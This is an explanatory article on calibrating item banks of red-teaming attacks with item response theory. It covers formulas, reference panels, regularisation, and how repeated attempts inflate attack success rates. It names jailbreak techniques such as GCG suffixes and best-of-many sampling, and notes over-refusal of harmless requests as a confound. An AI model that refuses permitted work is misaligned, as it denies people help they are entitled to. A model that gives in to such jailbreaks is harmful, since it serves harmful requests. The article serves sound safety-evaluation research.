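# Calibrated item banks for red-teaming language models

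## What is a calibrated item bank, and why would red-teaming use one?

A calibrated item bank is a pool of test questions whose difficulty has already been measured on many test-takers. Examiners can draw different tests from one bank and still report every result on the same scale. Educational testers have relied on the method for decades. Applying it to attacks on AI systems, known as red-teaming, is a recent idea that responds to a problem in that practice.

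Red-teaming means attacking a system to find out where it fails. When the system is a language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, the attack is usually text. A tester asks for something the model ought to refuse, or rewrites the request so that the model's safety training may not catch it (a jailbreak), and then reads the reply. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, count such methods among the most widely used for probing generative AI. Developers use them to look for vulnerabilities, detect memorised intellectual property, and check whether safety training holds up against requests that break the provider's rules.

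Red-teaming has traditionally produced a description of a model's failures and the tricks that caused them. Chouldechova and colleagues observe that people increasingly want numbers from it as well, so they can compare how vulnerable two models are or check whether last month's fix worked.

Red-teaming results are usually reported as an attack success rate, the share of attack goals that testers achieve against a model. If testers try 200 harmful requests and the model gives in to 24 of them, the rate is 12%. A judge decides whether each reply counts as a failure. The judge may be a person, a simple program that searches the reply for set phrases, or another language model. The rate also depends on how many attempts testers make per goal. An attack with a 1% chance of working on each try has about a 63% chance of working at least once in a hundred tries. An attack success rate is therefore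 hard to interpret without knowing how testers counted attempts.

Testing specialists call a single question an item. In red-teaming, an item is one test prompt, or one scripted exchange of several turns, together with a rule for scoring the model's response. An item bank is a collection of items, and calibration makes it usable for measurement. To calibrate a bank, testers give the items to a group of models, called the reference panel, and use the responses to estimate how hard each item is and how sharply it separates robust models from weak ones.

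### What an uncalibrated set of attacks leaves open

An attack success rate of 5% could come from a robust model that faced strong attacks or a weak model that faced feeble ones, and nobody can tell which without separate knowledge of the attacks. Comparing rates from two different sets of attacks can mislead because each rate estimates a different quantity. Chouldechova and colleagues draw an analogy to medicine, where no one would accept that a new treatment beats an old one based on two-year survival under the new treatment and three-year survival under the old.

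Item difficulty matters most when a test is too easy. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues, 2026) analysed six public safety benchmarks, which are fixed sets of prompts that everyone runs in full. One of them consists of 1,000 adversarial dialogues that people wrote for the AI company Anthropic. Of the 77 models with results on it, 67 responded safely to more than 95% of the items. Only items that some of those 67 models pass and others fail can help rank them. When Spagliardi and colleagues fitted a statistical model with a separate difficulty for each item, the 67 spread out over a wide range, and models with safety scores of 0.957 and 0.999 could lie almost five units apart on its scale.

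That spread deserves some caution. On 1,000 items, a score of 0.957 means 43 failures and a score of 0.999 means one. The fitted scale uses the logarithm of the odds, which already puts those two scores 3.8 units apart before anyone estimates the difficulty of a single item. The top model's position also depends on that one failure, and a second would lower its log-odds by 0.7. Calibration identifies the few items that provide the existing evidence, but it adds no new evidence here.

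How many items fail to distinguish between models depends on which models take the test. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) gave eight safety benchmarks to 192 models, from small open models to the leading companies' large proprietary ones. They report that nearly all models pass, or nearly all fail, many of the items in such benchmarks. But removing the items that had no valid answers or produced no disagreement at all only reduced the total from 5,255 to 5,067, because the models were so varied that almost every attack worked on at least one of them. A developer comparing two versions of its own best model would presumably find far more of these items useless.

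A collection of successful attacks also does not show which kinds of attack nobody tried. There can be many kinds to try. AIR-Bench 2024, one of the benchmarks that Spagliardi and colleagues used, divides harmful requests into 314 risk categories. Statistical analysis cannot fill gaps in coverage, because responses can show that an item is hard but give no information about a category with no items.

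### One bank, several tests

Truong and Koyejo's textbook *AI Measurement Science*, which appeared online in 2026, proposes a calibrated item bank as the remedy. Its chapter on adversarial testing, Stanford AIMS Lab's *Application*, likens ordinary red-teaming to examining a student by asking whatever questions come to mind. It then compares two ways of spending the same 50 hours.

In one plan, 50 testers each spend an hour trying many kinds of attack, such as jailbreaks, attempts to extract private data or draw out biased answers, and instructions hidden inside other text. In the other, five experts each spend ten hours on a single kind of attack, building elaborate attacks that unfold over several turns of conversation.

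The 50 testers' attacks come closer to representing everything that might go wrong, a property that testing specialists call content validity. But most of the attacks they write in an hour will probably be too weak to succeed against a robust model. The five experts' attacks are hard enough to tell one robust model from another, but they cover five categories at most. A test made only of such attacks also could not distinguish among weak models, since they would all fail nearly everything. Stanford AIMS Lab concludes that neither plan is better in every respect.

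The textbook's answer is to stop treating each red-teaming exercise as a separate event. Testers pool the attacks of both kinds in a bank, calibrate them once, and then draw whatever test the occasion calls for:

- a broad screening test, which spreads its items across all the categories;
- a targeted test, which takes hard items from a category where someone suspects a weakness;
- an adaptive test, which picks each item in the light of the model's earlier responses.

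Somebody still has to write both the many ordinary attacks that give a bank breadth and the few very difficult ones that give it depth. But an organisation does this work when it builds the bank, and afterwards does not have to choose between breadth and depth for every model it tests. Stanford AIMS Lab proposes that expert testers supply the depth and that language models, writing attacks in bulk, supply much of the breadth. Whether the bank saves enough work to justify building it depends on how often people reuse it.

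A written plan, which the textbook calls a test specification, comes before any of this. It lists the categories of attack, the minimum number of items for each, how difficulty should vary within each category, and the criteria a judge uses to decide that a response is a failure. Calibration deals only with difficulty, so coverage depends on the specification. A bank with excellent statistics but a careless specification would measure something precisely while missing whole kinds of misbehaviour.

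The specification should also require some harmless requests. A model that refuses everything on a sensitive subject, including a worried parent's sensible question, will have a very low attack success rate. Part of its apparent robustness is over-refusal, which means refusing harmless requests because they look harmful. A bank that contains only attacks can't distinguish over-refusal from real robustness.

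Stanford AIMS Lab points to two precedents for some of this. CheckList, a 2020 scheme by Marco Tulio Ribeiro and colleagues, sorted reusable tests of language software by the capability they probe. Dynabench is a platform where people write items that fool current models. The bank adds a measured difficulty for each item.

Even a good item bank cannot replace free-form red-teaming, in which testers receive only a vague instruction to make the model misbehave, because free-form testing finds failures that nobody had thought of. Stanford AIMS Lab recommends keeping it as a source of new items but considers it insufficient for standardised measurement, because the difficulty of those items is unknown until later.

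Storing attacks also has a drawback, because a stored attack cannot adapt to the model being tested. Chouldechova and colleagues distinguish direct attacks, which are built using the target system itself, from transfer attacks, which are built on a different system and then tried on the target. A stored item is a transfer attack for every model that comes out after the item was written. The expert who spent ten hours on a model read each reply and adjusted the next move, but the bank keeps only the final script. The bank therefore measures robustness to a known stock of attacks, and a low attack success rate on it does not show how a model would fare against a skilled, motivated attacker working on that model directly.

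The textbook supports its case with argument and simulated data, and does not report on a red-teaming bank in use. The closest real evidence comes from Spagliardi and colleagues and Fonseca Rivera and colleagues, who calibrated existing benchmarks. The items were mostly single prompts written for other purposes. Both groups tested the statistics on real models, but neither built a bank from a specification.

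### The scale behind the bank

The statistical method is item response theory, which is much older than language models. According to Clauser, Clauser and Clauser (2025), in *The History of Educational Measurement*, Frederic Lord began developing models in the early 1950s, the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch published the simplest version of the theory in 1960, and the statistician Allan Birnbaum reworked Lord's models into their now common form in 1968. Lord's 1980 book dealt with practical testing problems. David Weiss and Gage Kingsbury described computerized adaptive testing for education in 1984, and the GRE, the GMAT and the Duolingo test later adopted versions of it, according to *Survey of Computerized Adaptive Testing* (2024). AI researchers took up these methods much later. Hernández-Orallo (2016), in *AI Evaluation*, argued for them and noted that no AI benchmark was adaptive.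 That same year, Fernando Martínez-Plumed and colleagues applied item response theory to machine learning. Language processing researchers then used it, first to study datasets and leaderboards and later to shorten benchmarks.

The theory places models and attacks on one line. A model's position is its robustness, written θ (theta), which most papers call ability. An attack's position is its difficulty, written b. The further a model's robustness exceeds an attack's difficulty, the likelier the model is to resist. The version that both safety studies use, the two-parameter logistic or 2PL model, turns this into a probability:

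P(resist) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

When robustness equals difficulty, the exponent is zero and the probability is one half, so an item's difficulty is the robustness at which a model has an even chance of resisting it. The item's discrimination, a, sets how sharply the probability rises as robustness passes the difficulty. With a = 1, a model one unit above an item's difficulty resists it 73% of the time, and a model one unit below resists it 27% of the time. With a = 2, the figures are 88% and 12%. The simpler Rasch model gives every item the same discrimination, and calibration has to check whether that simplification holds for attacks.

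The scale is measured in logits, named after the logarithm of the odds. For an item with a = 1, each additional logit of robustness multiplies the odds of resisting by about 2.7. The zero point is a convention. Analysts commonly set it at the reference panel's average and make one unit equal to one standard deviation, so a model at θ = 1 is somewhat more robust than most of the panel. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Models*, the textbook's chapter on these formulas, compares the scale with degrees Celsius. Differences on both scales are meaningful, but a model at θ = 2 is not twice as robust as one at θ = 1, just as 20 degrees is not twice as hot as 10.

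A second formula gives the worth of an item. Fisher information is the amount by which one response narrows the estimate of a model's robustness, and in the 2PL model it is:

information = a² × P × (1 − P)

The product P(1 − P) is largest when P is one half and approaches zero as the outcome becomes certain, so a tester learns little from a result that was easy to predict. Information is also proportional to the square of discrimination, so doubling an item's discrimination quadruples the maximum information it can provide.

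Information from separate items adds up, and the sum determines how precise the final estimate is:

standard error = 1 / √(sum of the information)

Halving the error therefore takes four times the information. Spagliardi and colleagues use this expression to pick items for short tests, and note that it is approximate for the kind of estimate they compute.

The addition assumes that responses are independent of one another once the model's robustness is fixed, an assumption red-teaming can easily break. Stanford AIMS Lab warns that items with a shared context, such as a common prompt template, violate it. For example, if a model falls for a trick, it will tend to fall for most of twenty rewordings of it, and the formula will greatly overstate how much information the test produced.

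### A worked example

Suppose a model has a robustness of θ = 1 and a tester can choose among four invented items. Item A is easy. Items B and C are exactly at the model's level, but C discriminates twice as sharply as B. Item D discriminates as sharply as C but is much harder. The table also shows how many responses to each kind of item the tester would need to reduce the standard error to 0.3. The last column shows how informative the same items would be for a far weaker model.

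| Item | a | b | Chance that the model at θ = 1 resists | Information at θ = 1 | Responses needed for a standard error of 0.3 | Information at θ = −2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | −2 | 95% | 0.045 | 246 | 0.25 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 50% | 0.25 | 45 | 0.045 |
| C | 2 | 1 | 50% | 1.0 | 12 | 0.010 |
| D | 2 | 3 | 2% | 0.07 | 158 | 0.0002 |

One response to item C gives as much information about this model as about 22 responses to item A. A dozen well-chosen attacks would therefore measure the model as precisely as roughly 250 easy ones. An attack can also be too strong to measure a model well. Item D discriminates as sharply as C, but a response to it gives about a fourteenth as much information about this model, because the model almost always fails it.

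The example also shows a weakness of the raw attack success rate, which depends on the choice of attacks as well as on the model. The same model would have a rate of about 5% against a set of attacks like A and about 98% against a set like D. A reader who saw only the two percentages might think they came from a very safe model and a very unsafe one.

But how much information an item gives depends on the model being tested. For the weaker model at θ = −2, item A gives 25 times as much information as item C. A chapter entitled *Computerized Adaptive Testing* gives the example of a mathematics test with 1,000 questions, running from basic arithmetic to advanced calculus. Most of the questions would be useless for testing a fourth-grader, who couldn't answer them, and most would also be useless for testing a graduate student in mathematics, who wouldn't get them wrong. A bank therefore needs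 items at many levels of difficulty, and a test designer wants some idea of the model's robustness before choosing among them.

To score a model, the tester uses the known values of a and b for each item to find the θ that makes the observed pattern of resisting and failing most probable. If one model resists items A and B but fails C and D, and another resists A and C but fails B and D, each has an attack success rate of 50%. But their estimated robustness is 0.63 and 1.38 respectively, because the 2PL model weights each resisted item by its discrimination, and item C has twice the weight of item B. With only four items, both estimates have a standard error of about 0.9, which is too large to conclude that the second model is more robust. A real test needs enough information to distinguish models whose estimates differ by this amount.

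### Why different tests can share a scale

A calibrated bank can compare two models even if they faced different attacks. A raw pass rate depends on both the strength of the model and the strength of the attacks. The formula separates the two because, once calibration has fixed each item's a and b, the only unknown for a new model is θ. One developer can run 30 items from the bank and another can run 40 different ones, and both get an estimate on the same scale. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues identify this as the advantage over a raw pass rate, and Stanford AIMS Lab further claims that testers can score new models against the bank without recalibrating it.

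However, Stanford AIMS Lab derives the strict form of this property from the Rasch model, on the condition that the model fits the data. If one developer's system resists role-play attacks but not disguised requests, and a rival's system does the reverse, then their ranking depends on which items the testers draw, and one θ per system can't describe them both.

Spagliardi and colleagues warn that item parameters are specific to the models that supplied the responses and should not be read as intrinsic properties of the items. A difficulty of b = 1 describes how a particular panel of models fared against a particular attack. That description works well enough for a new model that differs from the panel mainly in being more or less robust. But if developers trained the new model on the attacks in the bank, an item may be far easier for that model than its recorded difficulty implies, and the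 model will look more robust than it is.

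## How are the items' parameters estimated, and how many models does that take?

To calibrate a bank, testers assemble a reference panel of models, give every item to each model, and record the results in a table called the response matrix. They then drop the items that don't distinguish between models, fit the item response formula to the rest, and check whether the estimates stay about the same when the panel changes.

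Two safety studies from 2026 differed in how many models they used and how often they ran each item. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues collected one response per item from up to 192 models, for a total of up to about a million responses. Wang, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks*, used only nine models but ran each item 40 times on each of them, for a total of about 720,000 responses. They call their method Dynamic Boundary Evaluation.

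### Collecting the responses

A panel needs models at many levels of robustness, just as a bank needs items at many levels of difficulty. The models in Fonseca Rivera and colleagues' panel ranged from about a billion weights to about a trillion. Wang and colleagues' nine models had between 4 and 72 billion weights.

Each row of the response matrix is a model and each column is an item. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues entered a 1 for a safe response and a 0 for a failure, while Wang and colleagues entered the number of successes out of 40. Wang's team built separate scales for four categories: refusing harmful requests, answering harmless requests that look harmful, following instructions with added constraints, and sticking to a correct answer when the user pushes back. For each category they generated 500 candidate items by combining plain requests with devices that make them harder to handle.

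Repeated attempts make sense because language models generate text partly at random. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues reduced the randomness by setting the temperature to zero, which makes a model output its most probable next word. When they collected responses to the Do-Not-Answer benchmark more than once, the typical model's result still changed on 2.8% of the items.

### Dropping uninformative items

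Fonseca Rivera and colleagues removed the items on which every model got the same result. But some items with mixed results are hardly more informative. Suppose the eight strongest models in a panel of nine always resist an attack and the weakest always fails. The average pass rate is 89%, which looks acceptable, but the responses only show that the item's difficulty lies somewhere between the weakest model and the other eight.

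Wang and colleagues therefore kept an item only if at least one panel model passed it in 20% to 80% of its attempts. They chose this rule after comparing 15 filtering rules. It kept between 183 and 416 of the 500 candidates in each category and preserved at least 91.8% of the information in the full pool. A tester with one response per model couldn't apply this rule, because one response can't show how often a model passes.

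To avoid running an item 360 times only to discard it, Wang and colleagues also worked out a cheaper schedule. Each model first attempts an item 14 times. If every model either passes all 14 or fails all 14, the tester drops the item. Otherwise, the tester runs the remaining 26 attempts. A model with a true pass rate of 20% has about a 4.4% chance (0.8¹⁴) of failing 14 times in a row, so the tester would rarely lose a borderline item. They calculate that the schedule would save 15% of the cost on average.

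### Fitting the formula

At the start, testers know neither the items' parameters nor the models' robustness. Joint maximum likelihood estimates both at once, by finding the values that make the whole response matrix most probable. If x is 1 when model m resists item j and 0 when it fails, the quantity to maximise is:

L = product over all m and j of P(m, j)^x × (1 − P(m, j))^(1 − x)

A computer can estimate the items' parameters and the models' robustness in alternating steps. It holds the items' parameters fixed while it improves the robustness estimates, then does the reverse, and repeats until the estimates barely change. The scale also needs a zero point, because adding the same amount to every θ and every b leaves all the probabilities unchanged. Wang and colleagues set the panel's average robustness to zero. The 2PL model needs a fixed unit as well, because doubling every θ and b while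 halving every a also leaves the probabilities unchanged.

The weakness of the joint method is that each new model brings another unknown. With a fixed number of items, this leaves a bias in the items' parameters that no number of extra models will remove. Marginal maximum likelihood avoids the problem by assuming that robustness follows a known distribution, usually a normal one, and averaging over it:

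L = product over all m of ∫ [product over all j of P(θ, j)^x × (1 − P(θ, j))^(1 − x)] φ(θ) dθ

Here φ is the assumed bell curve. The expression no longer depends on individual values of θ, so only the items' parameters remain to be estimated. The usual procedure starts with a guess at those parameters and calculates how probable each level of robustness is for each model. It then re-estimates the parameters using those probabilities as weights, and repeats. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues calibrated their items this way and scored the models afterwards.

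This method relies on abilities roughly following a bell curve. The abilities fitted in *Messier* (2026), a large collection of results from AI agents, don't quite do so. Their skewness is −0.98, which means there is a long tail of weak models. In Wang and colleagues' data, the choice of method hardly affected the order of the items, with rank correlations of at least 0.99 between the two sets of difficulties, but it did affect the spread. The joint estimates were 10% to 12% more compressed in three categories and about 8% more spread out in the fourth. This matters for adaptive tests, which rely on the distance between θ and b.

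### Items that split the panel perfectly

Discrimination is harder to estimate than difficulty, and with a small panel of models the estimate can grow without bound. Suppose four models have robustness −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5, and the two weaker ones fail an item while the two stronger ones resist it. The table shows the probability of this result under the 2PL model for different values of discrimination, with difficulty set at 0.

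| Discrimination (a) | Probability of the observed result |
|---|---|
| 1 | 26% |
| 2 | 49% |
| 5 | 85% |
| 10 | 98.7% |
| 20 | 99.99% |

The probability keeps rising as the curve gets steeper, so there is no best value, and the software eventually stops at whatever large number it has reached. But the first row shows that an ordinary item with a discrimination of 1 would produce the same split about a quarter of the time. With 20 models spaced evenly between −1.9 and 1.9, only about one in a thousand such items would split the models perfectly down the middle.

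These flukes are especially harmful in an item bank because information grows with the square of discrimination, so a test designer who picks the most informative items will pick the flukes first. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues measured the problem by randomly dividing their models into two halves and calibrating the items separately on each. The 25 items with the highest discrimination in one half kept only 28% of it in the other half on AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful requests, and 38% on HarmBench, a similar benchmark.

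The remedy is regularisation, which pulls estimates away from extreme values unless the data strongly support them. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues did this with prior distributions, which describe the values considered plausible before seeing the data. They put one prior on discrimination and another on the item's intercept, −ab. The second kept the difficulty estimates from becoming extreme for items that nearly every model passes or fails. Retention rose to 68% on AdvBench and 76% on HarmBench, and most estimates barely changed.

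Those figures are a large improvement, but an item that keeps 68% of its discrimination has only 46% of the peak information the designer expected. Some of the agreement also arises because the same prior pulls both halves' estimates towards the same typical value. A high retention rate therefore shows that the estimates are less exaggerated, but not that the calibration has found the items that discriminate best.

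Rank correlations between separate halves are more informative on that point. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) reports them for 102 models on a mathematics benchmark in 11 languages. Discriminations estimated from two halves of 51 models each correlated at 0.614 on average. The paper calls this strong agreement, and it suggests that items really differ in discrimination. But two panels of that size would still disagree about many of the best items. The paper also reports a correlation of 0.866 between each half and the full set, which is less impressive because the full set contains the half.

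Restraining discrimination alone may not be enough with a very small panel. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026) describes an attempt to fit a 2PL model to 15 language models with a penalty on discrimination. The penalty kept every item's discrimination at or below 1.70, but the fit never converged, and the other parameters grew extreme, with abilities from −15.9 to 11.1 and difficulties from −31.9 to 25.2. The Rasch model converged on the same data. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) applies priors to the language models as well as the items, which keeps abilities and difficulties from growing in this way.

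### How many parameters should each item have?

The 3PL and 4PL models extend the Rasch (or 1PL) and 2PL models. The 3PL model sets a minimum probability of passing an item, so even the weakest language model has some chance. Educational testers use it for multiple-choice questions, which students can guess. The 4PL model also caps the probability of passing below 100%, to allow for occasional slips by strong test-takers.

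More parameters always allow a closer fit to the data at hand, so analysts use criteria that penalise them. Two common ones are:

AIC = 2k − 2 ln L

BIC = k ln n − 2 ln L

Here k is the number of parameters, L is the maximised likelihood, and n is the number of models in the panel. Lower AIC and BIC values are better. With about 170 models, each extra parameter adds 2 to the AIC but about 5.1 to the BIC.

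The AIC favored the 2PL model over the Rasch model on all eight of Fonseca Rivera and colleagues' benchmarks, while the BIC favored the Rasch model on seven. On HarmBench, for example, giving each of the 296 items its own discrimination adds 295 parameters and lowers −2 ln L by roughly 1,200. That reduction exceeds the AIC's penalty for the added parameters (590) but not the BIC's (roughly 1,500), so only the AIC favors the 2PL model.

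Fonseca Rivera and colleagues chose the 2PL model because likelihood-ratio tests reject equal discrimination on all eight benchmarks and the fitted values vary about tenfold within each. They attribute the BIC result to its heavy penalty on extra parameters. The tenfold spread is weak evidence on its own, because a small panel produces a wide spread of estimates even when items hardly differ. Their stronger, practical reason is that their short tests choose items by discrimination and so need an estimate of it.

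The 3PL model improved the AIC only on HarmBench, and the 4PL model didn't improve it on any benchmark. On several benchmarks the 4PL model fit worse than the 3PL model, which means the software hadn't found the best solution, because the 4PL model includes the 3PL model as a special case. The panel was too small for the software to estimate that many parameters precisely.

Wang and colleagues preferred the Rasch model, partly because it has a property called specific objectivity. If the Rasch model is true, the order and spacing of the items are the same whichever suitable panel calibrates them, and only the zero point moves. The 2PL model lacks this property. Suppose attack X has a = 2 and b = 0, and attack Y has a = 0.5 and b = 0.5. A weak model at θ = −2 resists X about 2% of the time and Y about 22% of the time, so X is harder to resist. A model at θ = 1 resists X about 88% of the time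 and Y about 56% of the time, so Y is harder for that model.

The data may not have a property just because it is desirable, so Wang and colleagues also compared the models' predictions. They hid a tenth of the cells in each response matrix, fitted several models to the rest, and predicted the hidden cells. The Rasch model predicted best in three of the four categories and better than the 2PL model in all four. Relying on the BIC would have misled them here, since it favoured the richer models on the cells used for fitting.

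The exception was refusing harmful requests, the category closest to red-teaming. There the 3PL model predicted best, and the 2PL model was less than 1% worse than the Rasch model. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found some use for the 3PL model on only one benchmark, HarmBench, which also consists of harmful requests. They suspect that the floor comes from lenient judging of some items. But their other four benchmarks of harmful requests showed no such benefit, so the evidence for adding a floor is still weak.

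### What repeated attempts can and cannot replace

Fisher information can also be used to calculate how precisely a given panel of models estimates an item's parameters. The table below assumes an item with a = 1 and b = 0, and a panel whose robustness follows a standard normal distribution. It also assumes that robustness is already known exactly, so real errors would be larger.

| Models | Attempts per model | Standard error of difficulty | Standard error of discrimination |
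|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1 | 0.73 | 0.88 |
| 51 | 1 | 0.31 | 0.37 |
| 102 | 1 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| 192 | 1 | 0.16 | 0.19 |
| 9 | 40 | 0.12 | 0.14 |

Nine models with one attempt each are clearly useless for estimating discrimination. In the last row, surprisingly, nine models with 40 attempts each appear to give better estimates than 192 models with one. But the calculation counts only random error and assumes that every model follows the formula exactly. If one of the nine is unusually vulnerable to a certain trick, 40 attempts will measure that vulnerability very accurately, and it will become part of the item's estimated difficulty. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (Takayama and Shimizu, 2026) makes the general point that repeated queries may reduce noise but do not create new independent test-takers.

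What repeated attempts do very well is expose such weaknesses. Suppose the formula predicts that a model will resist an attack half the time, and it really resists 80% of the time. Analysts check for errors of this kind with a squared residual, which should average about 1 if the formula is correct. Its expected value is:

1 + N × (error)² / (P × (1 − P))

The expected value is 1.36 with one attempt, which is within the conventional acceptable range of 0.5 to 1.5, but about 15 with 40 attempts. Wang and colleagues saw this contrast in their data on constrained instructions. The average residual was 1.01 on the scale for single attempts, which looks like a perfect fit, but the repeated attempts showed that the formula did not fully account for the data.

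### Do the difficulties survive a change of panel?

Wang and colleagues tested stability in each category by removing each of the nine models in turn, recalibrating the items on the other eight, and comparing the new difficulties with the original ones. The order of the items hardly changed, and the lowest rank correlation was 0.978. Depending on the category, the median shift in difficulty was 0.08 to 0.12 logits and the 95th percentile was 0.34 to 0.52. The removed model's estimated robustness never changed by more than 0.082 logits, because errors in individual items largely cancel out over a few hundred items.

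They then simulated data in which the Rasch model was exactly true and ran the same test. The median shifts were only about 0.03 logits. The real items therefore moved 2.5 to 3.6 times as far as chance would explain, so their difficulties depend more on the choice of models in the panel than the Rasch model allows. In every category at least one item moved by more than 10 logits, although the whole panel spanned only about 2.2 logits in three of the four categories. A bank containing such items could still rank models well, but a tester who picked one of them for its recorded difficulty would be badly misled. Publishing a standard error or a stability figure for each item would help testers avoid them.

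Leaving out one model is also an easy test to pass, because each new panel shares eight of nine models with the original. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) reports similar results for 12 models on mathematics, coding and reasoning benchmarks, with average correlations of at least 0.97, and the same caution applies. Results can differ much more between panels with less overlap. *Coresets Before Score Sets* (2026) divided 18 models into three groups and used item response theory to identify items that behave alike. The resulting patterns had correlations of 0.30 to 0.92 across the groups, depending on the benchmark.

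### What simulations show

Real data can show that estimates are unstable but not which ones are right, because nobody knows an item's true parameters. In simulated data, the true parameters are known. Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, took realistic item parameters and ability distributions from six widely used benchmarks and generated response matrices under three common item response models. They then tried to recover the values they had put in, across 18,000 combinations of conditions.

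The items' parameters can be estimated by four methods. The first is marginal maximum likelihood. The second, Markov chain Monte Carlo, draws thousands of plausible sets of parameters to show the full range of uncertainty. *Variational Item Response Theory* (2020) reports that the computation this needs grows at least in proportion to the number of parameters. The third, variational inference, replaces that exact range with a simpler approximation that a computer can find faster. The fourth uses a pair of neural networks, as Zhou, Huang and colleagues do in *Lost in Benchmarks?*.

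Jiang and colleagues found that no estimation method was reliable in every setting. The classical methods could become infeasible on large benchmarks, and the methods designed for large benchmarks could give unreliable rankings and item parameters when the panel of models was small or its abilities were not normally distributed. A red-teaming bank could easily have many items and a small panel, since attacks take little effort to generate in bulk and the number of distinct models is limited. Calibrating each category separately, as both safety studies did in their main analyses, at least keeps the matrices small enough for the classical methods.

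No panel size guarantees a good calibration. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* cites a classical recommendation of at least 200 test-takers for a stable 2PL fit, and results from real panels are roughly consistent with it. Around ten varied models with many attempts each seem to be enough to rank most attacks by difficulty. Estimating discriminations reliably probably requires a couple of hundred models and regularisation, and even then the highest values are suspect.

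### Using probabilities instead of passes and failures

If models are scarce, another option is to get more information from each one. On a multiple-choice question, some models reveal the probability they assign to each answer. A model that gives the correct answer a probability of 0.9 and one that gives it 0.55 would both simply count as correct in an ordinary response matrix. Takayama and Shimizu keep the probability, q, and use it in place of the 0 or 1. Each response then contributes the following to the quantity being maximised:

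q ln P + (1 − q) ln(1 − P)

When q is 0 or 1, this is the ordinary 2PL likelihood. Models that give probabilities can therefore share a scale with models that give only right or wrong answers, as long as both kinds of response have the same average for a given ability and item.

In Takayama and Shimizu's simulations, the error in the items' parameters fell with the square root of the number of models, so halving it took four times as many. Adding 50 models that supplied probabilities to 100 with right-or-wrong answers reduced the error slightly more than adding another 100 with right-or-wrong answers. But adding models with right-or-wrong answers to 100 that supplied probabilities made the estimates worse at first, because the method gave the noisier responses equal weight. The size of these effects depends on how noisy the probabilities are, and Takayama and Shimizu chose that noise level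 for the simulations rather than measuring it.

The method is of limited use in red-teaming because an attack usually produces a free-text reply, and no single probability in the model's output corresponds to refusing. Many commercial models don't provide probabilities, and when a model reasons before answering, there is no answer probability to read immediately after the question. Probabilities could help calibrate multiple-choice safety tests. For other attacks, the closest substitute is the share of repeated attempts that the model resists, which Wang and colleagues recorded.

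### The panel behind the numbers

An attack's difficulty is relative to the panel, so it would change if the panel changed. If the panel's average defines zero, an attack with a difficulty of 1 would have a difficulty of −0.5 on a panel that was 1.5 logits more robust on average. That shift alone is harmless because it affects every item equally. Changing the kind of model on the panel is more serious because it can make some attacks harder relative to others. For example, adding ten models from a developer that trains all its models to resist role-play attacks will make those attacks look easier relative to the rest.

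Models from one developer often share training data, safety training and even starting weights, so they tend to fail in similar ways. Takayama and Shimizu found signs of this in 6,544 sets of results on MMLU, a large multiple-choice benchmark. On questions about government and politics, derivatives of Mistral's models formed a visibly separate group. Their estimated abilities differed from those of other models with the same average score, because they did well on different questions.

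Related models add less information than the same number of independent ones. Takayama and Shimizu warn that related language models can violate the assumption that test-takers are independent, which their standard errors, like most, rely on. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues' panel of 192 includes 36 models from Alibaba, 19 from Mistral, 17 from OpenAI and 16 from Google, so four developers supply nearly half of it. A standard formula from survey sampling gives an idea of the effect. If the results of m related models correlate at r, the models are worth about m / (1 + (m − 1)r) independent ones for estimating an average. Alibaba's 36 models would count as eight if the correlation were 0.1 and as about two if it were 0.5.

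The same problem affects the split-half test. A random split puts some of Alibaba's models in each half, so the halves will agree more than two panels from different developers would. Keeping each developer's models in one half would be a harder and more realistic test of whether a bank's parameters will hold for models from a new developer.

To deal with this problem, Wang and colleagues took no more than three of their nine models from any one family, and left out two further models trained to imitate DeepSeek's R1 because a similar one was already included. A different model was the most robust in each of the four categories, which suggests the panel was reasonably varied. But it covered only a few families, and nine models can't represent every way a language model might be trained. Testers with a larger budget will usually improve the calibration more by adding a model from a new developer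 than by adding another version of one they already have.

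## Do the scored responses show whether an attack succeeded?

A 0 in the response matrix may mean that a tester tried fifty times until something worked, that the judge misread a refusal, or that the request was harmless and the model was right to answer it. Calibration with ordinary fitting software counts every 1 as a resisted attack and every 0 as a real failure, so these errors carry over into the estimates of item difficulty and model robustness.

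### One attempt or many

In a comparison that Chouldechova and colleagues later re-examined, Huang and colleagues reported that their attack, which samples many replies to a plain request under different settings, succeeded on 89% of prompts against Llama 2 13B Chat. GCG, an established attack that adds an optimised string of characters to the request, succeeded on 31%. But Huang's team had picked the most promising of 392 replies to each prompt for their own attack (49 settings with eight samples each), and had given GCG one reply per prompt. An attack with a 1% chance of working on each attempt has a 98% chance (1 − 0.99³⁹²) of working at least once in 392 attempts.

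Chouldechova and colleagues then tested the effect of repetition alone. They took 160 plain prompts that Chu and colleagues had published and sent each one to Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times, with no jailbreak and at a temperature of 2.0, which makes the output very random. For 83% of the prompts, the judge counted at least one reply as a success. Chu and colleagues had reported 88% for the best of 17 jailbreaks, with about 50 attempts per prompt, and less than 60% for most of the others. They had reported 31% for the plain prompts, which they tried only once each. The two studies used different judges, so the 83% and 88% are not strictly comparable. Still, much of the jailbreaks' apparent advantage over plain requests could have come from the extra attempts.

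The success rate for a single attempt per prompt is not enough to calculate the rate for many attempts. Suppose attacks on one model always succeed for 10% of prompts and never for the rest, while attacks on another have a 10% chance of success for every prompt. Both models have a single-attempt rate of 10%, but with 50 attempts per prompt the first stays at 10% and the second rises to 99.5%. Chouldechova and colleagues found a less extreme case with the 13B model. Changing the settings left its single-attempt rate near 20%, except at the highest temperatures, but its best-of-49 rate rose because more prompts went from almost no chance of success to a small one. Stanford AIMS Lab therefore suggests reporting how success rates vary across prompts, since that distribution determines the success rate for any number of attempts.

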